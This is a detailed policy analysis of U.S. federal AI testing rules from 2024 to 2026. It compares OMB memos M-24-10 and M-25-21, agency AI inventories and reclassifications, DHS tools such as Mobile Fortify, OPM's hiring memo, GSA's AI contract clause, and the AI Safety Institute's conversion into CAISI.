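In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong to the model and others to the system or its use. On this view, the two federal duties complement each other. The example of the medical summaries supports this view, since dropping either test would have left a serious type of harm unexamined.

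But the duties complement each other only where both apply. If a private hospital uses the same model for the same summaries, M-24-10 does not require the hospital to test anything. OMB described the memo as regulating "agencies' own use of AI," which includes systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf but not a hospital's use of AI to treat its own patients. The developer may have sent red-team results to the Commerce Department, but those are confidential, and the hospital could not learn from them how often the model omits an allergy.

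Neither duty applies to a simpler tool. The first Epic Sepsis Model was a form of logistic regression, far too small to reach the computing threshold for developers' reports. According to Wong and colleagues, health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version for live predictions. More than 100 organizations were still using the first.

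The ACLU asked OMB to extend the memo to federally funded programs, but OMB did not. Depending on how OMB defined that term, the extension could have covered many hospitals that take Medicare and Medicaid payments. The statutes behind the memo concern agencies' own AI, so a rule for private hospitals would probably have needed a different legal basis.

Private hospitals do have guidance on AI, but unlike M-24-10, it contains no instruction to stop using tools they have not tested. In 2025 the federal office for health information technology published guides that call for "real-world testing and monitoring with local data." The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended monitoring the quality of AI tools and letting staff report safety problems.

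Federal testing could still help private hospitals indirectly. A vendor that fixes its product to pass VA's test will probably sell the improved version to everyone, and published results would help other hospitals decide which products to try. But those hospitals could not safely rely on the results alone. The second Epic model's alerts were right twice as often in Oregon as in Michigan, even after each hospital had tuned the model on its own patients.

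## One duty revoked and the other rewritten, January to April 2025

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). It revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. The order's opening explanation covers diversity programs, the border and climate policy, but not AI.

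M-24-10 stayed in force because OMB had issued it under two statutes as well as Biden's order. But Trump had revoked the orders that supplied some of its definitions. Young had taken the meaning of "AI red-teaming" from Executive Order 14110 and that of "algorithmic discrimination" from an order on racial equity. OMB would therefore have needed to edit the memo even if the new administration had supported it.

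On January 23, Trump gave reasons specific to AI in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wanted American "global AI dominance" and AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas." He told his advisers to look for anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind it. If that took time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. He treated M-24-10 more mildly, giving OMB 60 days to revise it "as necessary."

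The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), criticized Biden for "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI." It did not object to agencies testing their own AI, and it credited Trump with the first guidance on agencies' use of AI, in 2020. Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) reported that many people expected the rules against bias to draw extra scrutiny.

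### The request to keep the safeguards

On March 6, the ACLU (2025) and 12 other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Urban League, asked OMB's new director, Russell Vought, to keep M-24-10's minimum practices and transparency rules. They chose arguments that might appeal to the new administration. They wrote that harmful AI wastes taxpayers' money and that Trump's own 2020 order had told agencies to use AI where its benefits significantly outweigh its risks. They also linked notice to due process, the constitutional principle that the government may not take a person's liberty or property without telling them and letting them contest it.

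The groups defended real-world testing as the way to find harms that arise from how people use software, such as when operators misread an output or use a tool in a setting its makers did not foresee. They cited no studies, but the Oxford trial of medical chatbots later supported their point.

They also argued that federal law required the safeguards. The Advancing American AI Act does require agencies to keep inventories, but the argument was weaker for the minimum practices. The passage they quoted from the AI in Government Act directs OMB to identify best practices for assessing and reducing discriminatory impact and unintended consequences, which OMB could do by giving advice. The passage does not require agencies to test AI before using it or to stop using untested AI.

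### What the new memo kept and dropped

OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), on April 3, ten days after Trump's deadline. It replaced M-24-10 entirely but kept much of its structure and some of its sentences.

| Subject | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, with extra practices for rights-impacting AI | High-impact AI, with one set of practices |
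| Listed purposes | Two lists of 14, for AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome | One list of 15, for AI that is "a principal basis" for a decision or action |
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to actual use; results must show benefits and controlled risks | Testing and risk plans that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" |
| Independent review | Reviewer checks the impact assessment and test results | Reviewer comments on the impact assessment; an official signs to accept the risk |
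| Later testing | At least once a year, in a real-world context | Periodic, where feasible |
| Disparities between groups | Agency must measure them for rights-impacting AI and reduce harmful ones | No separate test; agency must document potential effects on civil rights |
| Public consultation | Agency must consult affected communities about rights-impacting AI | Agency must offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
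| Notice | To people the AI is likely to affect, and after an adverse decision by rights-impacting AI | No requirement |
| Opt-out | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Appeal to a person | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides, tells OMB within 30 days, certifies yearly and publishes a summary | The same |
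| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | No provision |
| Pilots | Encouraged as the last stage of testing; no general exemption | Exempt from the minimum practices, on four conditions |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, after eight months | April 3, 2026, after 365 days |

Merging the categories simplified the rules but kept the central test of whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action. The new definition leaves out harm to the environment, but it no longer requires the decision to be about "a specific individual or entity," which makes it harder to exclude software that forecasts crime by neighborhood.

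The change to the listed purposes matters more. M-24-10's lists also covered AI with a weaker influence on decisions, but M-25-21's list applies only to AI that is already a principal basis for a decision. Immigration officers, for example, treat the Hurricane Score as one factor among many, so a chief AI officer less cautious than Hysen could now argue that it is not on the list. The new list also omits several purposes that the coalition had named, including detecting emotions, monitoring children at school and making recommendations about child custody. These uses are still high-impact if they meet the general definition.

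M-25-21 also made it easier to decide that a listed use does not qualify. Previously, only the chief AI officer could make that finding, after a risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under the new memo, another "appropriate agency official" can make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the finding on request. Agencies still have to publish a summary, and the chief AI officer can reverse the decision.

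### Whether "real-world" still means the same thing

M-24-10 required agencies to test AI enough to ensure that it would work in "its intended real-world context." M-25-21 requires them to develop tests before deployment and "prepare risk mitigation plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes." "Real-world" now describes the results an agency expects rather than the setting of the test, and the grammar leaves it unclear whether the phrase applies to the tests or only to the plans.

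Under M-24-10, the agency in the earlier example should have tested the fraud tool on its own claims, with its own caseworkers. Under M-25-21, it could instead calculate the tool's precision from the vendor's sensitivity and specificity and the agency's own fraud rate, and reasonably call the result, about 16%, an expected real-world outcome. But the vendor's figures might not hold at the agency, as the sepsis studies showed for hospitals, and the agency would not learn how its caseworkers respond to flags.

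OMB also removed the burden of proof from the testing clause. M-25-21 requires the agency to identify the expected benefits, but an inconclusive test alone no longer counts against the AI. The agency must still stop using high-impact AI if it cannot properly reduce the risks or does not follow the minimum practices. That requires someone to conclude that the risks are too high, and a weak test makes that conclusion less likely.

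OMB kept the older idea in its purchasing advice. M-25-21 encourages agencies, where practicable, to keep checking the AI they buy, "including by testing in real-world conditions." OMB therefore had the stricter phrase available and used it only where compliance is optional. The natural reading is that field testing is now good practice but not a requirement, though this could be careless drafting. An agency that skips field testing can claim to have met the testing clause. The rule for AI whose code and data the vendor keeps secret survived almost word for word, so agencies must still test such products from the outside.

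M-25-21 does not mention red-teaming, and it drops the earlier advice that agencies require red-team results in contracts for generative AI. It refers agencies to a companion memo, M-25-22, for more on buying AI.

### Reviewers and the people affected

M-25-21 is slightly stricter than M-24-10 about who may serve as the independent reviewer. It requires someone "who has not been involved in the development" of the AI, while M-24-10 excluded only people "directly involved." But the reviewer now has less to do. Under M-24-10, the reviewer had to use the test results to check that the AI worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Under M-25-21, the reviewer identifies concerns or gaps in the impact assessment, and the comments go to the official who will accept the risk.

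That official must sign, which M-24-10 did not require, so a named person can be held responsible if the AI causes harm. But OMB also told agencies to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept risks. The new memo does not prevent the manager who wants the tool from signing despite the reviewer's objections.

M-24-10 required the agency in the earlier example to look for gaps like the one in its fraud tool, which wrongly flagged 4% of honest claimants in one group and 9% in another. M-25-21 dropped that test. The agency now has to document the potential effects on civil rights and its plans to limit unlawful discrimination, but it could do so without counting false alarms for each group. Later monitoring is supposed to identify effects that may violate civil rights laws, "where feasible." An agency that relies on this monitoring would find the gap only after the tool had flagged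 real people.

The right to a human review now covers every kind of high-impact AI. But M-25-21 does not require an agency to tell a claimant that it used AI in the decision. A person whose payments stop may appeal through the usual process without knowing there is an AI score to challenge.

### Pilots and the new deadline

An agency can run a pilot without completing the minimum practices if it meets these conditions:

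- the pilot is limited in scale and duration;
- the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification;
- people can choose whether to take part, when possible, with enough notice to decide;
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

An exemption of this kind is reasonable because an agency cannot test a tool on real cases without using it, and requiring every safeguard first would make such tests rare. M-24-10 exempted AI that an agency was only testing under controlled conditions or considering for purchase. The new exemption is much wider because it does not limit how many people a pilot covers or how many months it lasts, and it does not require the agency to measure anything. A benefits agency could run the fraud tool on every claim in one state as a pilot.

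OMB rescinded M-24-10 immediately but gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the new practices in place. M-25-21 requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying high-impact AI and to discontinue uses that do not comply, but it does not make clear whether either rule applied before the deadline. Agencies that had done the work in 2024 could reuse it, so the extra year mainly helped those that were behind. The five Homeland Security uses with extensions until December 2025 effectively gained four more months.

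### What became of the developers' reports

The developers' duty to report ended when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and the Commerce Department no longer had to collect their reports. Trump could still have demanded the same reports under the Defense Production Act, which had not changed.

Companies had already answered the January 2024 survey, and BIS would have needed to send new questions to learn about newer models. There is no known public notice withdrawing the survey. Trump's instruction to grant exemptions would have given a company that still had questions to answer a strong reason to ask BIS to drop them.

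In September 2025, almost eight months after the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department's spring agenda still listed the proposed rule on quarterly reports at the "Final Rule Stage." This is weak evidence that BIS intended to issue the rule, because such agendas list rules an agency might issue, and this one included unfinished items from several years earlier.

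BIS might still have had the legal power to finish the rule, but it no longer had a president who wanted the reports. Its draft in the Federal Register cites the Defense Production Act, Executive Order 13603 from 2012, and Biden's AI order as its legal authorities. Trump's January 20 order revoked only Biden's order.

No formal withdrawal of the proposed rule is publicly known either. A later summary of the department's agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list it among the completed or withdrawn rules. But the law firm covers only rules that affect international trade, and its summary of the spring 2025 agenda, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, omitted the AI reporting rule even though it was on that agenda. The rule may therefore have been formally withdrawn without appearing in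 the firm's list. Either way, companies had no duty to send the quarterly notices, because a proposed rule is not binding.

### Why the outcomes differed

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 instead of simply rescinding it because the statutes behind the agency duty required OMB to keep guidance in place and agencies to publish plans for following it every two years until 2036. M-25-21 cites the AI in Government Act for those plans. No statute required a president to collect red-team results. The statutes explain less about why the new memo included a duty to test AI or stop using it, since OMB could have satisfied them with something much weaker. OMB had also ignored its first deadline under the AI in Government Act for years, so the legal pressure was not overwhelming.

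Trump's 2020 order, Executive Order 13960, helps explain why OMB kept a testing duty at all. Trump had already told agencies to use AI that was accurate, reliable and effective, and M-25-21 repeatedly cites that order, so his administration could present agency testing as a continuation of its own policy. The coalition made the same argument in March, though there is no evidence that its letter changed any decision. But the 2020 order does not explain everything OMB kept. It did not require an independent reviewer or set up the waiver system that M-25-21 copied almost unchanged from Biden's memo, M-24-10, so OMB evidently found parts of that memo worth keeping for their own sake.

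Trump could also end the developer duty easily because BIS had never issued a final rule for it. By contrast, in January 2025 BIS did issue the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and models. The Trump administration said it would repeal that rule, and the spring agenda listed both a rescission and a replacement. Ending the quarterly reports required no comparable step. M-24-10 was not a regulation either, and OMB could rescind it with a single sentence in its successor.

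The remaining explanation, the administration's stated objection to burdens on companies, fits the difference best, because the developer duty fell on private companies and the agency duty on the government's own staff. An objection to paperwork alone would be weak, since BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry. But the administration's fact sheet also criticized "government control" over AI development, which suggests an objection of principle that a low estimate of hours would not answer. Part of the reason may also be that the order was Biden's, since Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal it, as Route Fifty noted, and he revoked it in a list of 78 orders and memoranda before giving any reason related to AI.

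Dislike of burdens also explains some of the cuts to the agency rules, such as the end of required notices and opt-outs, which take staff time. It does not fully explain the loss of the disparity test. M-24-10 directed agencies to reduce disparities that "decrease equity" and to consult "underserved communities," language close to the diversity policies that Trump attacked on his first day. M-25-21 drops both phrases but keeps references to unlawful discrimination. Agencies must still obey civil rights law, but OMB removed the test most likely to show them when their use of AI violated it.

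## Agency testing under the new memo, April 2025 to late 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. The public could follow their progress mainly through the annual inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to send OMB their inventories by December 22, 2025, publish them by January 28, 2026, and update them to reflect the April deadline. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to submit inventories.

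The form had one question on testing: "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" In 2024, OMB had asked whether the agency had tested the AI in an operational or real-world environment. An agency could now answer yes after a laboratory test and, arguably, after relying on the vendor's testing. Agencies had to answer this question and eight others about safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so they could leave all nine blank for a high-impact pilot.

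Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is 12%, compared with the 16% classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting a year earlier. Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses, 447, but classed only two as high-impact.

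### What agencies had done by the deadline

Shortly after the deadline, the trade publication FedScoop surveyed 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it had done about high-impact AI |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answered all nine questions for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
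| Labor | Listed one use, a tool that removes personal information; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one use, with monitoring plans unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two uses |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system; its one deployed high-impact use still lacked some practices |
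| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels; said it had not had to end any use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Posted no update and did not reply to FedScoop |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had not identified any high-impact uses.

NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails. Its inventory contradicts this, because independent review is one of the minimum practices, and NASA needed a finished review or a waiver if the AI was in full use. The Environmental Protection Agency was more candid. It said its offices were still confirming the status of their AI and would correct any problems.

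Two of the agencies that had posted nothing, Justice and Homeland Security, accounted for 38% of the federal government's high-impact AI uses. Justice had 114 and Homeland Security had 55, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's data. These included much of the AI used in policing and immigration enforcement.

A partial shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days, after a 43-day government shutdown the previous autumn. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research group, said this did not excuse missing a legal deadline that everyone had known about for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology added that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

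Two counts of OMB's combined file suggest that most agencies had documented very little. AI Analytics found that agencies reported finished pre-deployment testing for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses, reported unfinished testing for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information on risks.

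These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Many of the 318 uses were not deployed, so their agencies did not have to answer. OMB's file also appears to omit the answers that Veterans Affairs added in April. That department alone had completed the questions for 90 uses, twice as many as the whole file lists with finished testing. But an agency that leaves an answer blank for a deployed use has still failed to report, and outsiders cannot tell whether a test took place.

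### What Veterans Affairs disclosed about testing

The 90 deployed uses at Veterans Affairs (VA) include AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department's response to the deadline was the most substantial in the survey, given how much AI it had to cover. FedScoop did not report why VA pulled back the other four uses, which may have failed a test or lacked paperwork.

One inventory entry describes TERA Memorandum Automation, which helps staff complete memos about veterans' exposure to toxic substances by filling in answers from the veterans' records. VA reported 98.12% accuracy and an estimated 54,581 hours saved on more than 181,000 forms, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). That is about 18 minutes saved per form.

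What the accuracy figure means depends on what VA counted. If 98.12% of forms were entirely correct, about 3,400 of the 181,000 contained an error. But VA may have counted individual answers. Suppose each form has ten answers and errors are independent:

1 − 0.9812^10 ≈ 17%

About 31,000 forms would then contain at least one error. Staff may catch many of these errors before they affect a claim, but that depends on how they spend the 18 minutes they save. If they save time by no longer checking the records closely, they will miss more of the tool's mistakes. A real-world test could measure the accuracy of both the tool's first drafts and the finished memos.

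The entry is still more informative than many. OMB does not ask for an accuracy figure on its form, and Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* describes most entries in the 2025 inventory as about a sentence long. Air Force Times reported that VA also warned that undetected errors in several of its medical tools could affect care, and said that training and oversight reduced the risk. The department requires an impact assessment and a plan for reducing risks before it deploys any high-impact system.

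In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to M-24-10, said that VA had published more about its safeguards in 2024. VA may have kept the safeguards and disclosed less about them, but Friedler said the change left her much less confident that the department was being careful.

VA also leaves its two general-purpose chatbots out of its count, although clinicians use them to write notes and summarize records. The VA Office of Inspector General found that most of the clinical prompts it examined did a similar job to Ambient AI Scribe, which VA does class as high-impact. A VA AI leader explained that the guidance was to minimize bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level," which closely follows M-25-21's wording on who may accept risks.

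OMB's reporting rules make this kind of gap easy to miss. Agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including writing first drafts and summarizing long reports. They must still list any high-impact use separately, but this depends on someone recognizing it as high-impact. The chief AI officer's office may mistake a clinician's use of a chatbot to draft a medical note for ordinary document drafting.

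The inspector general's team used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence for its review. It checked the output against the source material and concluded that its use was not high-impact, because the team did not base decisions on the AI. When the same product is used for medical notes, however, an error can harm a patient.

### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph a person and search government records for a match. The app can also compare fingerprints. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed the app twice in its January 2026 inventory, once for Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and once for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The department classed both uses as high-impact. Agents had been using the app since May 2025,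 a month after OMB issued M-25-21.

Eight months after that launch, ICE was still working on its impact assessment and had not identified the app's potential impacts. It had not finished its plans for monitoring, set up a fail-safe, or created a way for people to contest a result. FedScoop's wording suggests that pre-deployment testing was also unfinished, as it was for an ICE tool that scored job applicants' résumés. Pre-deployment testing is meant to find serious faults before they affect anyone, which it cannot do if it is still under way eight months after launch.

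The face recognition results that DHS published in January 2025 cannot fill this gap. The department released them before agents began using the app, and the best-described test was of airport machines that compare a traveler's photo with the one on their ID. Searching a database is harder because every additional record is another chance of a false match. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and an agent searches a million records for someone who is not in them. Treating the comparisons as independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

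1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

At the airport, the same software would wrongly match a traveler to someone else's ID only once in a million tries. These numbers are invented. A developer can reduce false matches by requiring faces to be more alike, but the software then misses more true matches, especially when a photo taken on the street is dark or blurred. A useful test would measure both kinds of error on photos that agents take in the field, using a database as large as the real one.

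The news site 404 Media first reported on the app, and Democratic lawmakers sought to limit its use. Anex-Ries said that some of DHS's AI uses were among the greatest threats to people's fundamental rights, which made rigorous safeguards more important. Anex-Ries also complained that the inventory's descriptions of prominent tools did not match accounts of how agents used them.

The department did not respond to FedScoop's questions about the inventory. Its entry describes Mobile Fortify as a way to help agents verify identities. In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But an inventory can be complete without showing that a tool works, because agencies can answer "in progress".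 Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had by then generally filled in the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses. Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July to the tools that had lacked documented safeguards.

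### Reclassification

An agency can keep using an AI system without the required testing by deciding that the use is not high-impact, calling it a pilot, or granting a waiver. The first was by far the most common in the 2025 inventories. Agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not, according to FedScoop's analysis of OMB's file.

DHS had 46 such uses in January 2026, compared with the 27 that Eric Hysen, then its chief AI officer, had excluded in 2024. One is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps officers who arrest and deport people by extracting information from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that ELITE only produces addresses in a standard format, and that these are not a principal basis for any decision about a person.

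That reasoning is plausible if "decision" means the choice of whom to arrest. But M-25-21 also covers actions, and officers who receive a wrong address may go to the wrong home. Varoon Mathur, a former senior adviser on AI at OMB, found both the classification and the lack of information about safeguards "jarring."

Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had treated as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024 but no longer considered high-impact in 2025. Nine were Justice Department law enforcement uses. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The downgraded uses include software that sorts threats received by FBI field offices. Agents may make every decision themselves, but if the software ranks a serious threat too low, they may read it too late.

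M-25-21 uses the phrase "a principal basis," which allows for more than one. Some agencies seem to read it more narrowly, as if a person's involvement in the decision were enough to exclude the AI. Friedler told FedScoop that the language made little technical sense, because AI often works by informing a person, and it can be hard to say how much the information mattered. Friedler thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. That standard would cover far more AI, so agencies would have to spend time testing some tools that have little influence on decisions.

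Some reclassifications look reasonable. Energy downgraded two uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and ordinary office work with such software rarely determines anyone's rights or safety. The department did not explain its decision to FedScoop. NASA said it had identified three uses as potentially high-impact but found after assessment that they did not meet the criteria. It said most of its AI remained in research because of strict safety standards for human spaceflight.

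DHS's explanations for downgrades varied widely in its July update. The department downgraded the Consular Consolidated Database, which officers use to screen visa applicants with face recognition, saying it works as an advanced search function. CBP gave no reason for downgrading Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity and erased the safeguard information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this possibly the most troubling entry in the update, because CBP had "deleted the evidence" of its own work.

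The Transportation Security Administration reclassified its Answer Engine, a screening tool, as high-impact. It described the tool's safeguards but said an appeal process was not applicable. Bowman praised the reclassification but objected to the lack of appeals, since an error could stop someone from traveling or lead to their detention.

### Pilots and retired uses

ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis tool became operational in September 2025. In the July 2026 update, ICE changed its status back to pilot without explanation and removed its answers about safeguards. Those answers had all been "in progress," so the public lost little information. The reclassification mattered because a high-impact pilot can be exempt from the minimum practices.

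A tool in use for ten months could still meet the memo's limits on a pilot's scale and duration if ICE had reduced the number of officers using it or set an end date. Outsiders cannot tell whether ICE did either without an explanation from the agency. Relabeling the tool as a pilot did not by itself excuse ICE from testing it if testing was practicable.

VA was still piloting Ambient AI Scribe when the inspector general reviewed the department's AI, but it applied the safeguards for high-impact AI anyway. An agency can therefore test a tool on real patients without making full use of the pilot exemption.

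An inaccurate inventory entry can also hide a lack of testing, because readers have no reason to look for test results for a tool listed as not yet deployed. The July update showed that ICE had been using a real-time translation tool since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Bowman noted that officers had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before this appeared in the public inventory.

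DHS also retired several uses, including the Hurricane Score. ICE had used the score since February 2019, and DHS had cleared it after the 2024 bias test. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. OMB's form still had no question about why an agency had retired a use.

### Waivers

Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The inventory also classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it did not need a waiver.

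The waiver also covered the review and not the test, so the agency did not use it to avoid testing. Most agencies had little reason to seek a waiver, because reclassifying a use frees it from every minimum practice at once. Anex-Ries expected waivers to become more common as agencies refined their approach.

A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 gave the department's chief AI officer a broader waiver power. The officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Bowman objected that such a waiver could last indefinitely, that the department would not have to tell lawmakers or the public about it, and that the department's privacy and civil rights staff would have no separate check on it. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan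 Center, a legal policy institute, feared that a capable officer could always find a justification.

The directive says a waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the chief AI officer should still have to report and publish any waiver of its minimum practices. The new waiver power matters more for rules that DHS set for itself, because OMB's reporting requirements do not clearly cover them. ICE told FedScoop that its use of AI remained subject to governance and reporting requirements, and that it would assess a new surveillance contractor's AI against the directive.

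### Human review and the hiring memo

M-25-21 lists employment decisions among the purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the federal workforce, encouraged agencies to reclassify AI used in hiring. Its director, Scott Kupor, advised in a memo of August 27, 2026, that several common uses are generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) lists them as writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, reviewing files before an offer, and analyzing hiring data.

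OPM argued in the memo that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. In OPM's view, the official's own review justifies the decision. OPM did not claim that any human involvement is enough. Kupor argued that failing to adopt AI might be harming the speed and quality of hiring. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

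This reasoning works better for the applicants AI recommends than for those it does not. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a tool recommends 20. An official who reads those 20 files carefully may reach an independent decision about each. The other 480 people get no such review unless the official also reads their files, which would take up much of the time the tool saved. For them, the tool's output looks very much like a principal basis for rejection.

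An agency could reduce this problem by having staff review a random sample of low-ranked applicants, but that would be the kind of performance test the agency no longer has to conduct. Anex-Ries welcomed OPM's clear instructions but called its treatment of applicant evaluations the most striking example of how a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still not be subject to the safeguards. The memo states that classifying AI as high-impact does not prohibit agencies from using it, which weakens the case for avoiding that classification.

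Independent review also takes staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported this view from an IT official at the Department of Agriculture. One official's remark does not show that federal hiring managers lack time to read applications. But if an agency exempts a tool because staff check its output, and then cuts those staff, the tool stays in use after the reason for its exemption is gone.

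### New conditions for buying language models

Agencies also got new rules for buying large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. A July 2025 executive order required them to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles," and in December 2025 OMB told agencies in a memo how to apply those principles in their contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, then wrote a standard contract clause. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from existing rules, which let agencies use it before formal rulemaking had finished (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

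GSA's AI acquisitions clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, it requires contractors to provide documentation and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles on request. The government may also evaluate a model for "unsolicited ideological content." Contractors must also make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty.

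These conditions give agencies more power to examine a product than M-24-10 did, because that memo only encouraged them to seek test results in generative AI contracts. But the new requests for testing methods concern the unbiased AI principles, while M-24-10's examples of what to test for included discriminatory, misleading and unsafe outputs. A description of a vendor's methods is also less useful than the results, although it can help an agency judge whether the tests were serious.

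Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. A tester would need a definition before deciding which prompts to use and which answers to count as failures. Without one, two agencies could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

Anex-Ries thought the final clause was much less open to political misuse than earlier drafts. The clause provides only part of the evidence an agency needs when testing high-impact AI under M-25-21, because a vendor's check for ideological bias does not cover the errors a model makes in the agency's own work.

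## Federal testing of frontier models after the reports ended, 2025 to 2026

Developers' duty to report red-team results ended in January 2025, but the government continued to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The AI Safety Institute tested the models under agreements with the companies, so its work did not depend on the reporting duty.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

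On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

CAISI kept the institute's core work. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in those made by adversaries, and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome to American technology.

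Lutnick wanted the evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks," and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had listed those subjects and the ability of AI systems to act autonomously. Lutnick did not assign CAISI to test for autonomy, but it still could, since he gave only examples.

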